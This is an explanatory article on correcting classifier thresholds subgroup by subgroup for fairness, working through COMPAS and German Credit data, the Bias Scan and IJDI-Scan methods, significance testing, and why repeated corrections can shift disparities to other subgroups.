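# Correcting classifier thresholds one subgroup at a time: when fixing one group creates disparities in others

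## Scores, thresholds and error rates in subgroups

A binary classifier sorts people into two classes, such as those who will repay a loan and those who will default. It usually works in two stages. A statistical model first gives each person a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the person belongs to the positive class. People who score above a threshold then receive a positive decision, and everyone else receives a negative one. "Positive" refers only to the class, so when the positive class consists of people who will reoffend or default, a positive decision is unfavorable to the person who receives it.

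A classifier that applies a threshold to a score can make mistakes much more often for some groups than for others. One remedy is to leave the model unchanged and move the threshold for the group that fares worst. Researchers have automated this with a program that repeatedly searches the population for the worst-treated subgroup and changes the threshold for its members.

### Counting the errors

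The news organisation ProPublica assembled the COMPAS dataset from public records in Broward County, Florida. It covers 7,214 defendants whom a commercial risk assessment tool, also called COMPAS, scored in 2013 and 2014. The outcome in the dataset is a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any rating above "low" (5 or more on a scale of ten) as a positive decision, and reports the counts for all defendants and for Black defendants. Subtracting the second set of counts from the first gives the row for everyone else.

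| Group | Not rearrested, rated low | Not rearrested, rated higher | Rearrested, rated low | Rearrested, rated higher | FPR | TPR | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 | 44.8% | 72.0% | 51.4% |
| Everyone else | 1,691 | 477 | 684 | 666 | 22.0% | 49.3% | 38.4% |
| All defendants | 2,681 | 1,282 | 1,216 | 2,035 | 32.3% | 62.6% | 45.1% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people truly in the negative class who receive a positive decision. Police did not rearrest 1,795 of the Black defendants, and 805 of those had a medium or high rating, which gives an FPR of 44.8%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people truly in the positive class who receive a positive decision. Police rearrested 1,901 of the Black defendants, and 1,369 of those had a medium or high rating, which gives a TPR of 72.0%. The remaining 28.0% is the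 false negative rate. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs.

The FPR is calculated only from defendants who were not rearrested, so an error in ProPublica's COMPAS data does not affect it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people screened after 1 April 2014 if they did not reoffend, because two years had not yet passed, but had kept them if they did. The file therefore contains 998 too many reoffenders, and its base rate is 45.1% rather than 36.2%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false negative rates, so the table is sound enough for comparing error rates but a poor guide to how often defendants in Broward County reoffend.

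### One threshold, unequal rates

A gap of almost 23 points in FPR between Black defendants and everyone else does not necessarily mean that the score is faulty. For example, two groups of 100 people might be given a calibrated score, meaning that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend and 20% of those with a score of 0.2 do. Group A has 50 people at each score. Group B has 20 people at 0.6 and 80 at 0.2. The threshold is 0.5 for everyone.

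In group A, the classifier flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, out of 60 who would not have reoffended, so the FPR is 33%. In group B, it flags 20 people, 8 of them wrongly, out of 72 who would not have reoffended, so the FPR is 11%. The TPRs are 75% in group A and 43% in group B. Each score matches the reoffending rate of the people who have it, and the error rates differ because more of group A's members score above the cutoff.

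If a group has n(s) members at score s and the scores are calibrated, its FPR is the sum of n(s)(1 − s) over the scores above the threshold, divided by the same sum over all scores. Two groups with different distributions of risk therefore need not have equal FPRs. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, regard unequal error rates as an expected consequence of any algorithm that captures individual risk accurately.

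*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which each member of one group has a 51% probability of reoffending and each member of another has a 49% probability. The scores equal these probabilities, so they contain no error. A threshold of 50% gives the first group an FPR of 100% and the second an FPR of 0%. This disparity arises only because the threshold falls between the two probabilities. At a threshold of 52% both rates would be 0%, and at 48% both would be 100%.

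Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally still keep the single threshold, because it treats people of similar risk alike. Equalising error rates often means classing low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members of another as low-risk. Menghani and colleagues agree that base rates matter, and could accept the same 100-point gap if the two groups' risks were 99% and 1%. But they object to using any difference in base rates, however small, to justify any difference in error rates. That objection is hard to answer for the 51% and 49% groups, because the cutoff separates people with nearly identical risks.

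The case for a single threshold also depends on the scores measuring the right thing. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially low-level ones such as minor drug use. So when the outcome is an arrest, as it is for COMPAS, a score can predict it well and still overstate the risk of offending for one group.

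### Subgroups, and what separate checks miss

A subgroup is a set of people who share one or more attributes, such as women under 25. Its complement is everyone else, and its disparity is its error rate minus the complement's. For Black defendants in COMPAS, the FPR disparity is 44.8% minus 22.0%, or 22.8 percentage points. Compared with white defendants alone, the gap is about 21 points.

Subgroups can overlap. A 22-year-old woman charged with a felony belongs to the subgroups of women, defendants under 25 and felony defendants, and to every combination of these. She also belongs to the complement of every subgroup that excludes her. One decision about her therefore counts in many comparisons between a subgroup and its complement.

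Checking one attribute at a time can miss a combination of attributes that a classifier treats badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to suit one party. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, they describe a population split evenly by race and by sex, with the two independent, and a classifier that gives positive decisions to all Black men and white women and to no one else. Men, women, Black people and white people each receive positive decisions 50% of the time, so checking by race or by sex alone reveals no disparity, even though the rate is 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women. If the true outcome is a coin toss unrelated to either attribute, the FPRs follow the same pattern.

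The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study of commercial image classifiers, in which the disparities for combinations of gender and skin tone were larger than the separate gender and skin tone disparities added together.

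Larger gaps at intersections need careful interpretation because some increase is almost guaranteed. The rate for a race is a weighted average of the rates for the men and women of that race, so the widest gap among the intersections can never be smaller than the gap between races. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) audited a model that predicts strokes in 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and already used separate thresholds for subgroups. The TPR gap was 0.018 by race, 0.032 by gender and 0.094 by race and gender together, but the disparities were about as large as random group membership would produce. Fewer than 9% of the patients had a stroke, so the TPR of a small intersection is based on very few people.

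Equal error rates cannot be required for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate on the people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the requirement to subgroups that a fixed class of rules can describe, and they weight each gap by size. Their condition for false positives is α × β ≤ γ, where α is the share of the whole population that belongs to the subgroup and is truly negative, β is the absolute difference between the subgroup's FPR and the overall FPR, and γ is the tolerance. For Black defendants in COMPAS, α is 1,795/7,214, or 0.249, and β is 0.125, so the product is 0.031. For a subgroup of twenty people who did not reoffend, all wrongly flagged, the product would be only 0.002. The weighting guards against chance findings, but it also lets a small group with a very high error rate meet the condition.

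Even with that restriction, there are many subgroups. Menghani and colleagues describe COMPAS defendants by sex, race, whether they are under 25, number of prior offences and degree of charge. They define a subgroup by choosing any non-empty set of values for each attribute, which gives 11,907 subgroups, including the whole population.

Menghani and colleagues' other dataset, German Credit, is far worse in this respect. It describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 attributes and labels each a good or bad credit risk, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). Menghani and colleagues take the bad risks as the positive class and use nine of the attributes, which yield more than 24 billion possible subgroups, most of which must be empty or duplicates.

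*South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected release of the German Credit dataset, dates the loans to 1973–75 and reports severe coding errors in the common version. The 300 bad loans were deliberately oversampled, so the 30% base rate is a poor guide to the rate among real borrowers. Sex cannot be recovered from the data because single men and women who are not single share a code. Menghani and colleagues use a version that has a column for sex anyway, but any result about female borrowers deserves little weight.

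### A threshold for each group, and the correction loop

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe the basic remedy, which is to keep the scores and give each group its own threshold. Raising a group's threshold lowers both its FPR and its TPR. The pairs of rates at all possible thresholds form the group's ROC curve, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on that curve.

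Equal opportunity, the weaker of the two criteria that Hardt and colleagues define, requires only equal TPRs, and one fixed threshold per group can achieve this if the ROC curves are continuous. Equalized odds requires equal TPRs and equal FPRs, so fixed thresholds can satisfy it only where the groups' curves meet. The curves may meet only at a point with a bad trade-off, or only at the useless ends where the classifier flags everyone or no one. Hardt and colleagues get around this by choosing a group's threshold at random between two values, which means that two members of the same group with the same score can receive different decisions. The 51% and 49% groups need such randomness to reach any rate between 0% and 100%, since everyone in a group shares one score and a fixed threshold flags all of them or none.

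Separate thresholds greatly reduced the differences in FPR and TPR between Black defendants and everyone else on COMPAS. Menghani and colleagues converted each rating into the share of defendants with that rating who reoffended, so that the usual cutoff became 0.45. They then tried 0.5 for Black defendants and 0.4 for everyone else. The FPR was 34.3% for Black defendants and 32.5% for the others, and the TPR was 62.8% and 61.0%, so each gap shrank from almost 23 points to less than 2. The change also made one type of error more common in each group. Among Black defendants who reoffended, the share rated low rose from 28.0% to 37.2%. Among other defendants who did not reoffend, the share rated high rose from 22.0% to 32.5%.

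That experiment had one group, chosen in advance, and its complement. With many attributes the obvious extension is a separate threshold for every finest combination of values, and it soon runs out of people. The five COMPAS attributes make 144 combinations, with an average of 50 defendants in each. The nine German Credit attributes make 115,200, for 1,000 borrowers. Němeček and colleagues reject treating each intersection as a new protected group for this reason. The correction loop that Menghani and colleagues tested deals with broader, overlapping subgroups instead, one at a time:

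1. Scan the possible subgroups for the one whose disparity is statistically strongest.
2. Give the members of that subgroup a new threshold, which brings their error rate to the complement's or to within an allowed gap.
3. Recompute the decisions and error rates for the whole population.
4. Scan again, and repeat until the scan finds no significant disparity or another stopping rule applies.

Step 2 deals only with the subgroup that the scan has just found, so the largest disparity may move to another subgroup instead of shrinking. Menghani and colleagues ran the loop on both datasets and found that the largest disparity usually shrank from one pass to the next.

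## Finding the subgroup to correct

The correction loop starts by searching for the subgroup with the statistically strongest disparity. For this step, Menghani and colleagues adapted Bias Scan, a method that Zhang and Neill (2016) developed in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* to find subgroups whose risk a classifier overestimates or underestimates.

### How a scan scores a subgroup

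Bias Scan works with odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Its null hypothesis is that the classifier's scores give the right odds for everyone. The alternative is that the true odds in one subgroup are q times what the scores imply. Bias Scan gives each subgroup a log-likelihood score, which measures how much better the alternative fits the subgroup's outcomes than the null.

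Menghani and colleagues turned this into a test of error rates by changing the inputs. Their FPR-Scan keeps only people whose true outcome is negative. It replaces each person's outcome with the decision made about them, and each person's score with the FPR of the whole population. TPR-Scan does the same with people whose true outcome is positive. Both scans require q to be greater than 1, so they search only for subgroups that receive positive decisions too often.

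Suppose a subgroup has n true negatives, the classifier flagged k of them, and the population's FPR is p. The log-likelihood score is

F = max over q > 1 of [k ln q − n ln(1 − p + qp)]

The best multiplier q is the subgroup's odds of a false positive divided by the population's odds. For example, a subgroup might have 100 true negatives, 50 of them flagged, in a population with an FPR of 30%. The subgroup's odds are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the population's are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, so q is 2.33. Then 1 − p + qp is 1.4, and F = 50 × 0.847 − 100 × 0.336, or about 8.7. The decisions are therefore about e^8.7, or roughly 6,100, times as probable with this multiplier as with equal rates.

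If the rates stay the same, F grows in proportion to the size of the subgroup. A subgroup of 1,000 true negatives with the same 50% FPR would score 87, and one with ten would score 0.9. On COMPAS, the formula gives Black defendants a score of about 61. Menghani and colleagues' FPR-Scan found a stronger disparity (135.7) for defendants of every race except "Other" who had more than five prior offences.

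Zhang and Neill ran the original Bias Scan on 6,172 COMPAS defendants and found that the ratings underestimated the risk of those with more than five prior offences. That group's predicted reoffending rate was 60%, but its actual rate was 72%. A loop based only on FPR-Scan would miss this and raise the threshold for a group whose scores are already too low. The two scans' results are compatible, because a high-risk group can have a high FPR even if its scores are not inflated.

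### Searching one attribute at a time

An attribute with five values has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty sets of values, so four attributes of this kind define 31⁴, or about 920,000, subgroups. A fifth attribute raises the number to almost 29 million. Instead of scoring them all, Bias Scan improves one attribute at a time:

1. Start with some set of values for each attribute.
2. Pick an attribute at random, hold the others fixed, and find the set of its values that gives the highest log-likelihood score.
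3. Continue with the other attributes until no change to a single attribute raises the score.
4. Start again from randomly chosen sets, and keep the best subgroup from all the starts.

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) explains why step 2 is fast. For a fixed q, the score is a sum of contributions from each value of the attribute, so the best set contains exactly the values whose contributions are positive. As q increases, each contribution changes sign at most twice. An attribute with m values therefore has at most 2m − 1 ranges of q to check, with one candidate set in each. The six race categories in COMPAS give at most 11 candidates, instead of all 63 non-empty sets.

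Step 2 gives the exact answer for one attribute, but the search can still stop at a local maximum. Suppose there are 100 true negatives in each of four groups, and the FPR is 50% for young men, 60% for older women, and 5% for both young women and older men. The population's FPR is 30%. Young men score 8.7 and older women score 19.2. A search that starts from young men never reaches older women, because it would have to change sex and age at the same time. Changing either attribute alone produces a subgroup with an FPR of 27.5% or 5%, which is below the population's rate and scores zero, so the search stops at young men.

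Restarts make this less likely. In the example, a search that starts from the whole population reaches older women in two steps. Boxer and colleagues used 500 starts on COMPAS. However, restarts can't prove that the best subgroup found is the best overall. COMPAS has only 11,907 subgroups, so a computer could score every one, and there seems little reason to risk missing the best one.

For larger problems, Němeček and colleagues used mixed-integer optimisation on datasets with up to 56 million intersections. This method is exact, so it can prove that no subgroup has a larger violation than the one it finds. It is not a direct replacement for Bias Scan, because they maximised a size-weighted gap instead of the log-likelihood score and considered only subgroups that fix each attribute at a single value or ignore it.

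### How much of a gap a difference in risk can excuse

FPR-Scan counts any gap in FPR as a disparity, whatever the cause. Menghani and colleagues propose a more lenient criterion, under which a subgroup suffers "insufficiently justified disparate impact" (IJDI) only if its FPR gap exceeds λ (lambda) times the gap in base rates. The criterion for fairness is

FPR(S) − FPR(complement) ≤ λ × [p(S) − p(complement)]

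where p(S) is the average estimated probability of reoffending among the true negatives in subgroup S. If the subgroup's average is no higher than the complement's, its FPR may not be higher either.

Setting λ to 0 requires equal rates, while a very large λ allows almost any gap if the subgroup has a slightly higher risk. For the 51% and 49% groups, with an FPR gap of 100 points and a risk gap of 2 points, λ must be at least 50 to allow the disparity. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, about 1.02 would be enough.

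IJDI-Scan searches for violations of this criterion. It replaces the population's FPR in the score with an expected rate for each person. This rate is the population's FPR plus λ times the difference between the person's estimated risk and the average among true negatives. Suppose all 100 true negatives in the worked example have an estimated risk 10 points above that average. At λ = 1, their expected rate is 40%, and the log-likelihood score falls from 8.7 to 2.0. At λ = 2, the expected rate is 50%, which matches the observed rate, so the score is zero.

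On COMPAS, the choice of λ changed both the subgroup that the first scan found and the strength of the result:

| λ | Subgroup with the strongest FPR disparity | Log-likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than five prior offences; every race except "Other" | 135.7 |
| 0.3 | More than five prior offences; every race except white and "Other" | 74.5 |
| 1 | More than five prior offences and a felony charge; Black, Hispanic or Native American | 9.2 |
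| 3 | None | 0 |
| 10 | None | 0 |

Menghani and colleagues' results for German Credit are less reliable because the three scores are the same for λ = 0 and λ = 0.3, even though the subgroups differ. This looks like a copying error.

There is some evidence that a moderate λ helps a scan find faults in the scores themselves. In one experiment, Menghani and colleagues generated outcomes from known probabilities and then inflated the predictions for one randomly chosen subgroup. When the inflation was small, IJDI-Scan located the subgroup more accurately at intermediate values of λ than at zero or very high values. At zero, subgroups with high base rates had larger gaps, which made the one with inflated predictions harder to find. The scan worked almost as well with probabilities estimated from the data. That was a fairly easy test, though, because logistic regression both generated and estimated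 the probabilities.

#### Where λ comes from

Menghani and colleagues derive λ from the costs of errors. Let c(FP) be the cost of a false positive and c(FN) the cost of a false negative. Flagging someone with risk p then has an expected benefit of p × c(FN) − (1 − p) × c(FP), which equals p × [c(FP) + c(FN)] − c(FP). The benefit therefore rises with risk at a rate of c(FP) + c(FN). Against this they set c(Δ), the cost to society of each false positive in a subgroup beyond the number that the average rate would produce. A disparity is justified if the extra benefit of flagging higher-risk people is at least as large as its cost, which gives

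λ = [c(FP) + c(FN)] / c(Δ)

Putting a number on c(Δ) is the hard part. Menghani and colleagues suggest asking a policymaker to compare two systems. For example, the first might have an FPR of 40% for one group and 20% for another, while the second has the same FPR for both. The policymaker says how high the shared rate would have to be before they preferred the first system. The ratio of c(Δ) to c(FP) is four times the difference between that rate and the first system's average of 30%, divided by the 20-point gap between its groups.

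An answer of 40% makes c(Δ) twice c(FP). If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, λ is then 1. An answer of 33% gives a λ of 3.3. On COMPAS, the scan finds a subgroup to correct when λ is 1 and would probably find none when λ is 3.3, so a difference of seven percentage points in the answer to a hypothetical question can determine whether the loop makes any corrections.

Menghani and colleagues consider this dependence on λ perhaps the most important limitation of their criterion, and question whether whoever chooses λ will represent the people it affects. They suggest consulting members of the affected groups, or publishing results for many values of λ so that readers can judge. Publishing a range is reasonable for an audit, but it does not help much with a correction loop, which needs a single value because λ is also used to set the new threshold.

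The base rates are also open to challenge. If unequal policing has raised a group's rearrest rate, setting λ above zero means accepting more false positives in that group because of the increase.

### Testing whether the disparity could be chance

The highest of thousands of log-likelihood scores will usually be above zero even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Menghani and colleagues check for this with a randomization test:

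1. Redraw each true negative's decision at random, using the probability under the null hypothesis. For FPR-Scan in the worked example, this is 30% for everyone.
2. Run the complete scan on the synthetic dataset and record the highest score.
3. Repeat this for a large number of synthetic datasets.
4. Treat the real subgroup as significant if its score is above the 95th percentile of the synthetic maxima.

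The real subgroup has to be compared with maxima because it was itself the maximum found by a search. If an auditor had chosen the subgroup in the worked example beforehand, chance would produce 50 or more false positives out of 100 only about twice in 100,000 samples. That result is much weaker evidence if the auditor picked the subgroup from 11,907 candidates. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of candidates. It would require a probability below about 4 in a million, and the subgroup would fail because its probability is about 20 in a million.

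That standard is too strict because many of the candidates share most of their members, so their tests are far from separate. The randomization test allows for this overlap by repeating the same search on each synthetic dataset. This takes more computing time, since 999 synthetic datasets require 1,000 scans, counting the one on the real data. Boxer and colleagues use a similar test that shuffles group membership instead of redrawing decisions, and they accept the extra time because a Bonferroni correction would miss many more real disparities.

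Kearns and colleagues criticised Bias Scan for considering all possible subgroups, which they said creates a severe multiple-testing problem and a risk of overfitting. The randomization test handles multiple testing reasonably well, but overfitting remains something of a concern. One of the significant subgroups that Zhang and Neill found on COMPAS consists of 202 women charged with misdemeanours who had ratings of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. It is hard to see why this subgroup would include ratings of 3 and 9 but not 4. Zhang and Neill found it even though they penalised the scores of subgroups with complicated descriptions.

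Zhang and Neill also repeated their analysis on several datasets with half of the data held out. The significant subgroups were biased in the same direction in the held-out half, but by less. A correction based on the gap in the scanned data is therefore likely to be too large, and scanning the same data repeatedly makes the problem worse.

### Choices in setting up the scan

#### One direction or both

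When a decision harms the people who receive it, there is a good case for scanning only for FPRs that are too high. The scan then finds the people whom errors hurt most, and the loop never raises a group's low FPR by wrongly flagging more of its members. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes tests for one direction and for both, and treats recidivism as a one-directional case because only a high predicted risk is a disadvantage. In medical screening, the harmful direction may be the opposite, since a low TPR means missed illness. TPR-Scan would need q below 1 to find groups with a low TPR.

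Searching in both directions can reveal a small favoured group. If only young women have a low FPR, the disadvantaged group is everyone else. Bias Scan cannot describe that group with one set of values for sex and one for age, so an upward scan would find only part of it, such as men. However, searching both ways adds candidates, which raises the threshold for significance.

#### The complement or a fixed target

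A subgroup's complement is the natural comparison if the aim is equal treatment within the population. But the complement's error rate changes whenever a correction alters decisions outside the subgroup, so a subgroup that passed an earlier scan can fail a later one. A fixed target avoids this. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests groups against a known reference value and allows a set tolerance around it. However, someone has to choose the target, and a poor one could mean that every group needs correcting.

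Boxer and colleagues compare members of a protected class with similar people outside it. In their version of the COMPAS data, the FPR was 44% for Black men and 19% for other men. This comparison avoids mixing differences by race with differences by sex, and they adjust for prior offences in the same way. The method relies on statistical models to estimate what the rate would have been without bias, so a bad model can create a disparity or hide one.

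#### Minimum size

The log-likelihood score favours large subgroups but does not exclude tiny ones. With a population FPR of 30%, eight true negatives who all received positive decisions would score 9.6, more than the 100 people in the worked example. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) suggests a minimum of about ten members for measuring calibration, and also gives noisier subgroups less weight. For an FPR, the minimum should apply to true negatives, since only they affect the rate. Even ten is very few for a threshold correction, because each decision moves the FPR by ten percentage points.

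Any minimum group size leaves some people unprotected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that part of this loss is unavoidable. It calculates how extreme a group's rate of negative decisions must be at each group size for a test to detect a disparity. In a very small group, even the most extreme rate may not be enough. Under FPR-Scan's null hypothesis of a 30% false positive rate, two people whose true label is negative would both receive positive decisions by chance 9% of the time, so a group with only two such people could never provide significant evidence at the 5% level.

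#### Listed groups or learned ones

An auditor can avoid the search by listing the groups in advance. This makes the audit easy to explain, and affected people can dispute the list before anyone sees the results. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* tests each listed group and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. Disparities in small groups can still go undetected. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* simulated 1,000 people in 26 groups, or about 38 per group, and in one comparison its method detected only 47% of the groups that truly exceeded the tolerance. A list also misses any intersection the auditor did not think of. The toolkit in *humancompatible.detect* (2025) searches the intersections automatically so that its users can design a remedy for the worst-affected group.

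Kearns and colleagues' program, GerryFair, instead learns the subgroup. It fits linear regressions to predict which people have error rates above or below the population's, and treats those people as the subgroup. This can handle many attributes and does not require dividing ages or incomes into bands. But Kearns and colleagues proved that finding violations is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of subgroup, so violations may still exist when a fast auditor finds none. Němeček and colleagues confirmed that this matters in practice. On census data, their solver consistently found subgroups with notably larger violations than GerryFair did, and it could do so even with a five-minute limit.

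Boxer and colleagues also found that their scan was better than GerryFair at locating a subgroup with deliberately biased predictions. Their test favoured the scan somewhat, because they defined the biased subgroups by sets of attribute values, the same form that the scan searches. GerryFair did about as well for some types of bias that affected an entire protected class. Another advantage of the scan for a correction loop is that people can read and dispute its subgroup descriptions, such as "under 25 and charged with a felony". A linear rule can set new thresholds just as easily, but it would be much harder to explain to a defendant why it applied to them.

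## Setting the new threshold and scanning again

Once the scan has found a subgroup, Menghani and colleagues calculate a new threshold for its members from the scores of the subgroup's true negatives.

### The quantile rule

The calculation starts with a target for the subgroup's FPR, which is the complement's FPR plus the gap that λ allows:

target = FPR(complement) + λ × [p(S) − p(complement)]

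The allowed gap is never less than zero. The new threshold is the (1 − target) quantile of the scores of the true negatives in S, so at most the target share of them score above it. A loop that corrects TPRs does the same with true positives.

Suppose the complement's FPR is 25%, and the subgroup has 100 actual negatives, of which the classifier flags 50. If λ is 0, the target FPR is 25%, so the new threshold is the 75th percentile of their 100 scores. If λ is 0.5 and the subgroup's average risk is 10 points above the complement's, the target is 30% and the threshold is the 70th percentile.

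The correction changes no decisions outside the subgroup, so the complement's FPR doesn't change and the subgroup immediately meets the criterion, but only on the data used to set the threshold. With a target of 25%, a threshold based on 100 true negatives will typically miss the target by about 4 percentage points among new people, and one based on 20 will miss by about 10. Because nobody knows in advance who will reoffend, the threshold also has to apply to everyone in the subgroup, so it lowers the TPR along with the FPR.

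The target is a maximum, and the FPR can end up well below it when many people share a score. COMPAS has only ten ratings, so a group's FPR can take at most eleven values. If the target falls between two of them, the rule raises the threshold to the rating that gives the lower value. If every actual negative in the subgroup has the same score, a target of 25% lowers the FPR from 100% to 0%, and the subgroup then has a lower FPR than its complement.

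The rule also overwrites earlier corrections, because it gives every member of the subgroup the new threshold. Suppose the first correction sets a threshold of 0.7 for people with more than five prior offences, and 40 of their 200 actual negatives still score above it, so their FPR is 20%. The second correction then gives everyone under 25 a threshold of 0.6. This lowers the FPR for young people overall, because most of them still had the original threshold of 0.45. But if ten actual negatives belong to both groups and score between 0.6 and 0.7, the classifier flags them again, and the first group's FPR rises to 25%.

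### One correction by race

For the single correction on COMPAS, Menghani and colleagues picked the thresholds by hand and compared four combinations:

| Threshold, Black defendants | Threshold, others | FPR, Black defendants | FPR, others | TPR, Black defendants | TPR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 44.8% | 22.0% | 72.0% | 49.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 34.3% | 22.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
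| 0.45 | 0.40 | 44.8% | 32.5% | 72.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 34.3% | 32.5% | 62.8% | 61.0% |

Changing either threshold alone closes a little under half of the FPR gap. By ProPublica's counts, the higher threshold spares about 189 Black defendants a wrong high rating, while the lower one gives a wrong high rating to about 228 other defendants. With both changes, total errors, including missed reoffenders, rise from 2,498 to about 2,550, or from 34.6% to 35.4% of defendants. Raising only the threshold for Black defendants would reduce the total slightly, to about 2,480, but leave an FPR gap of more than 12 points.

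Equalising the error rates also changes how well a high rating predicts rearrest in each group. At the common threshold, police rearrested 63% of the Black defendants with a high rating and 58% of the other defendants with that rating. With separate thresholds, the figures are about 66% and 54%, so the gap grows from less than 5 points to 12. (The extra reoffenders in ProPublica's file inflate all four figures.) *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value as one that remains when a designer equalises the error rates and people's behaviour stays fixed.

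The quantile rule would have made a larger change than this hand-picked pair of thresholds. With λ = 0, it would leave the other defendants' threshold unchanged and lower the FPR of Black defendants to 22.0%, which allows at most 394 false positives. A threshold of 0.5 still produces about 616, so the rule would have to set a higher threshold, and the TPR of Black defendants would fall below 62.8%.

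The hand-picked pair corrects the gap between these two groups, lowering the log-likelihood score for Black defendants from about 61 to about 0.4. But it was not meant to correct the strongest disparity in the first scan, which affected people of nearly every race with more than five prior offences.

### Repeated corrections

For the loop itself, Menghani and colleagues listed the first three subgroups that the scan found and corrected at each value of λ. On COMPAS, the FPR results were:

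| λ | Scan | Subgroup | Log-likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | More than five prior offences; every race except "Other" | 135.7 |
| 0 | Second | Under 25; every race except "Other" | 83.3 |
| 0 | Third | 25 or over, with at least one prior offence; Black or Native American | 47.9 |
| 0.3 | First | More than five prior offences; every race except white and "Other" | 74.5 |
| 0.3 | Second | Under 25; every race except Native American and Asian | 47.6 |
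| 0.3 | Third | 25 or over, with one to five prior offences; Black or Native American | 27.1 |
| 1 | First | More than five prior offences and a felony charge; Black, Hispanic or Native American | 9.2 |
| 1 | Second | Women under 25 with a felony charge and either no prior offences or more than five; Black, Hispanic or white | 7.5 |
| 1 | Third | Five or fewer prior offences; Black | 10.4 |

At λ = 0, the second and third corrections overwrote much of the first. The second replaced the threshold for everyone under 25 in the first subgroup, and the third replaced it for the subgroup's Black and Native American members aged 25 or over. The first correction's threshold then still applied only to white, Hispanic and Asian defendants aged 25 or over. Menghani and colleagues published neither the new thresholds nor the error rates after each correction, so it is unclear whether the first subgroup's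 FPR stayed down.

The scores at λ = 0 fell quickly, but the third scan still found a disparity of 47.9, which is not far below the 61 that Black defendants as a whole scored at the start. The other runs produced these scores in the first, second and third scans:

| λ | COMPAS, TPR | German Credit, FPR | German Credit, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146.3, 72.2, 42.2 | 53.5, 27.8, 21.3 | 37.9, 23.1, 20.5 |
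| 0.3 | 39.7, 27.9, 24.0 | 53.5, 27.8, 21.3 | 34.1, 21.7, 22.4 |
| 1 | 23.8, 9.1, 4.4 | 30.7, 17.8, 13.4 | 44.3, 21.4, 19.1 |
| 3 | None found | 15.2, 7.9, 4.5 | 44.0, 63.0, 44.2 |
| 10 | None found | 2.7, 14.5, 5.8 | 42.5, 1.6, 0.9 |

Across both tables, the top score fell in 28 of the 32 steps from one scan to the next. Two of those falls are probably duplicates, because of the apparent copying error in the German Credit results. The four rises were from 7.5 to 10.4 on COMPAS, and from 2.7 to 14.5, from 21.7 to 22.4 and from 44.0 to 63.0 on German Credit.

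The TPR loop on COMPAS found much the same people as the FPR loop. At λ = 0 it corrected the threshold for Black and Native American defendants with more than five prior offences, then for people under 25 with at least one. The overlap is unsurprising because a group with high scores tends to have both a high FPR and a high TPR. But correcting a high TPR means missing more of the people who will reoffend, which benefits them but is bad for anyone they harm. On German Credit, most of the subgroups were borrowers with long loans and little money in their accounts.

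Menghani and colleagues are most interested in the subgroups that appeared at λ = 1, such as the young women facing felony charges. They regard these as subtle biases in COMPAS that a scan with a very low or very high λ would miss. That may be right, but the scan found these subgroups only after corrections had changed decisions about other people. The third subgroup in the TPR run, white women under 25, shared no members with the first two, so the classifier's decisions about them had not changed, while the TPR of everyone else had fallen. The loop could therefore have created some or all of their disparity.

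### Why the top score sometimes rises

Menghani and colleagues argue that the rises occur because correcting one subgroup lowers the error rate outside another, which makes the second subgroup look worse by comparison. The rise on COMPAS fits this explanation well. The third subgroup at λ = 1 was Black defendants with five or fewer prior offences. The first correction covered only people with more than five, so it changed no decisions in the third subgroup but lowered the FPR among everyone outside it.

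A small drop in the expected rate can noticeably raise a subgroup's score. Suppose a subgroup has 1,500 true negatives and an FPR of 38%. Its score is 8.3 if the expected rate for everyone in it is 33%, and rises to 12.0 if corrections elsewhere reduce that rate to 32%.

However, the same numbers could arise if the first scan had missed this subgroup. Bias Scan's search can stop at a local maximum, so the 9.2 it found may not have been the highest score. Black defendants with five or fewer prior offences might have scored above 10 from the beginning. Scoring them using the original decisions would be an easy way to check. A result above 9.2 would mean that the first scan missed them, and a lower one would mean that the corrections raised their score. Menghani and colleagues don't report this figure. Scoring all 11,907 COMPAS subgroups before and after each correction would remove the doubt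 from every step.

For COMPAS, the authors' explanation seems more likely to me, because a search with restarts is unlikely to go wrong with only five attributes that have few values each.

 

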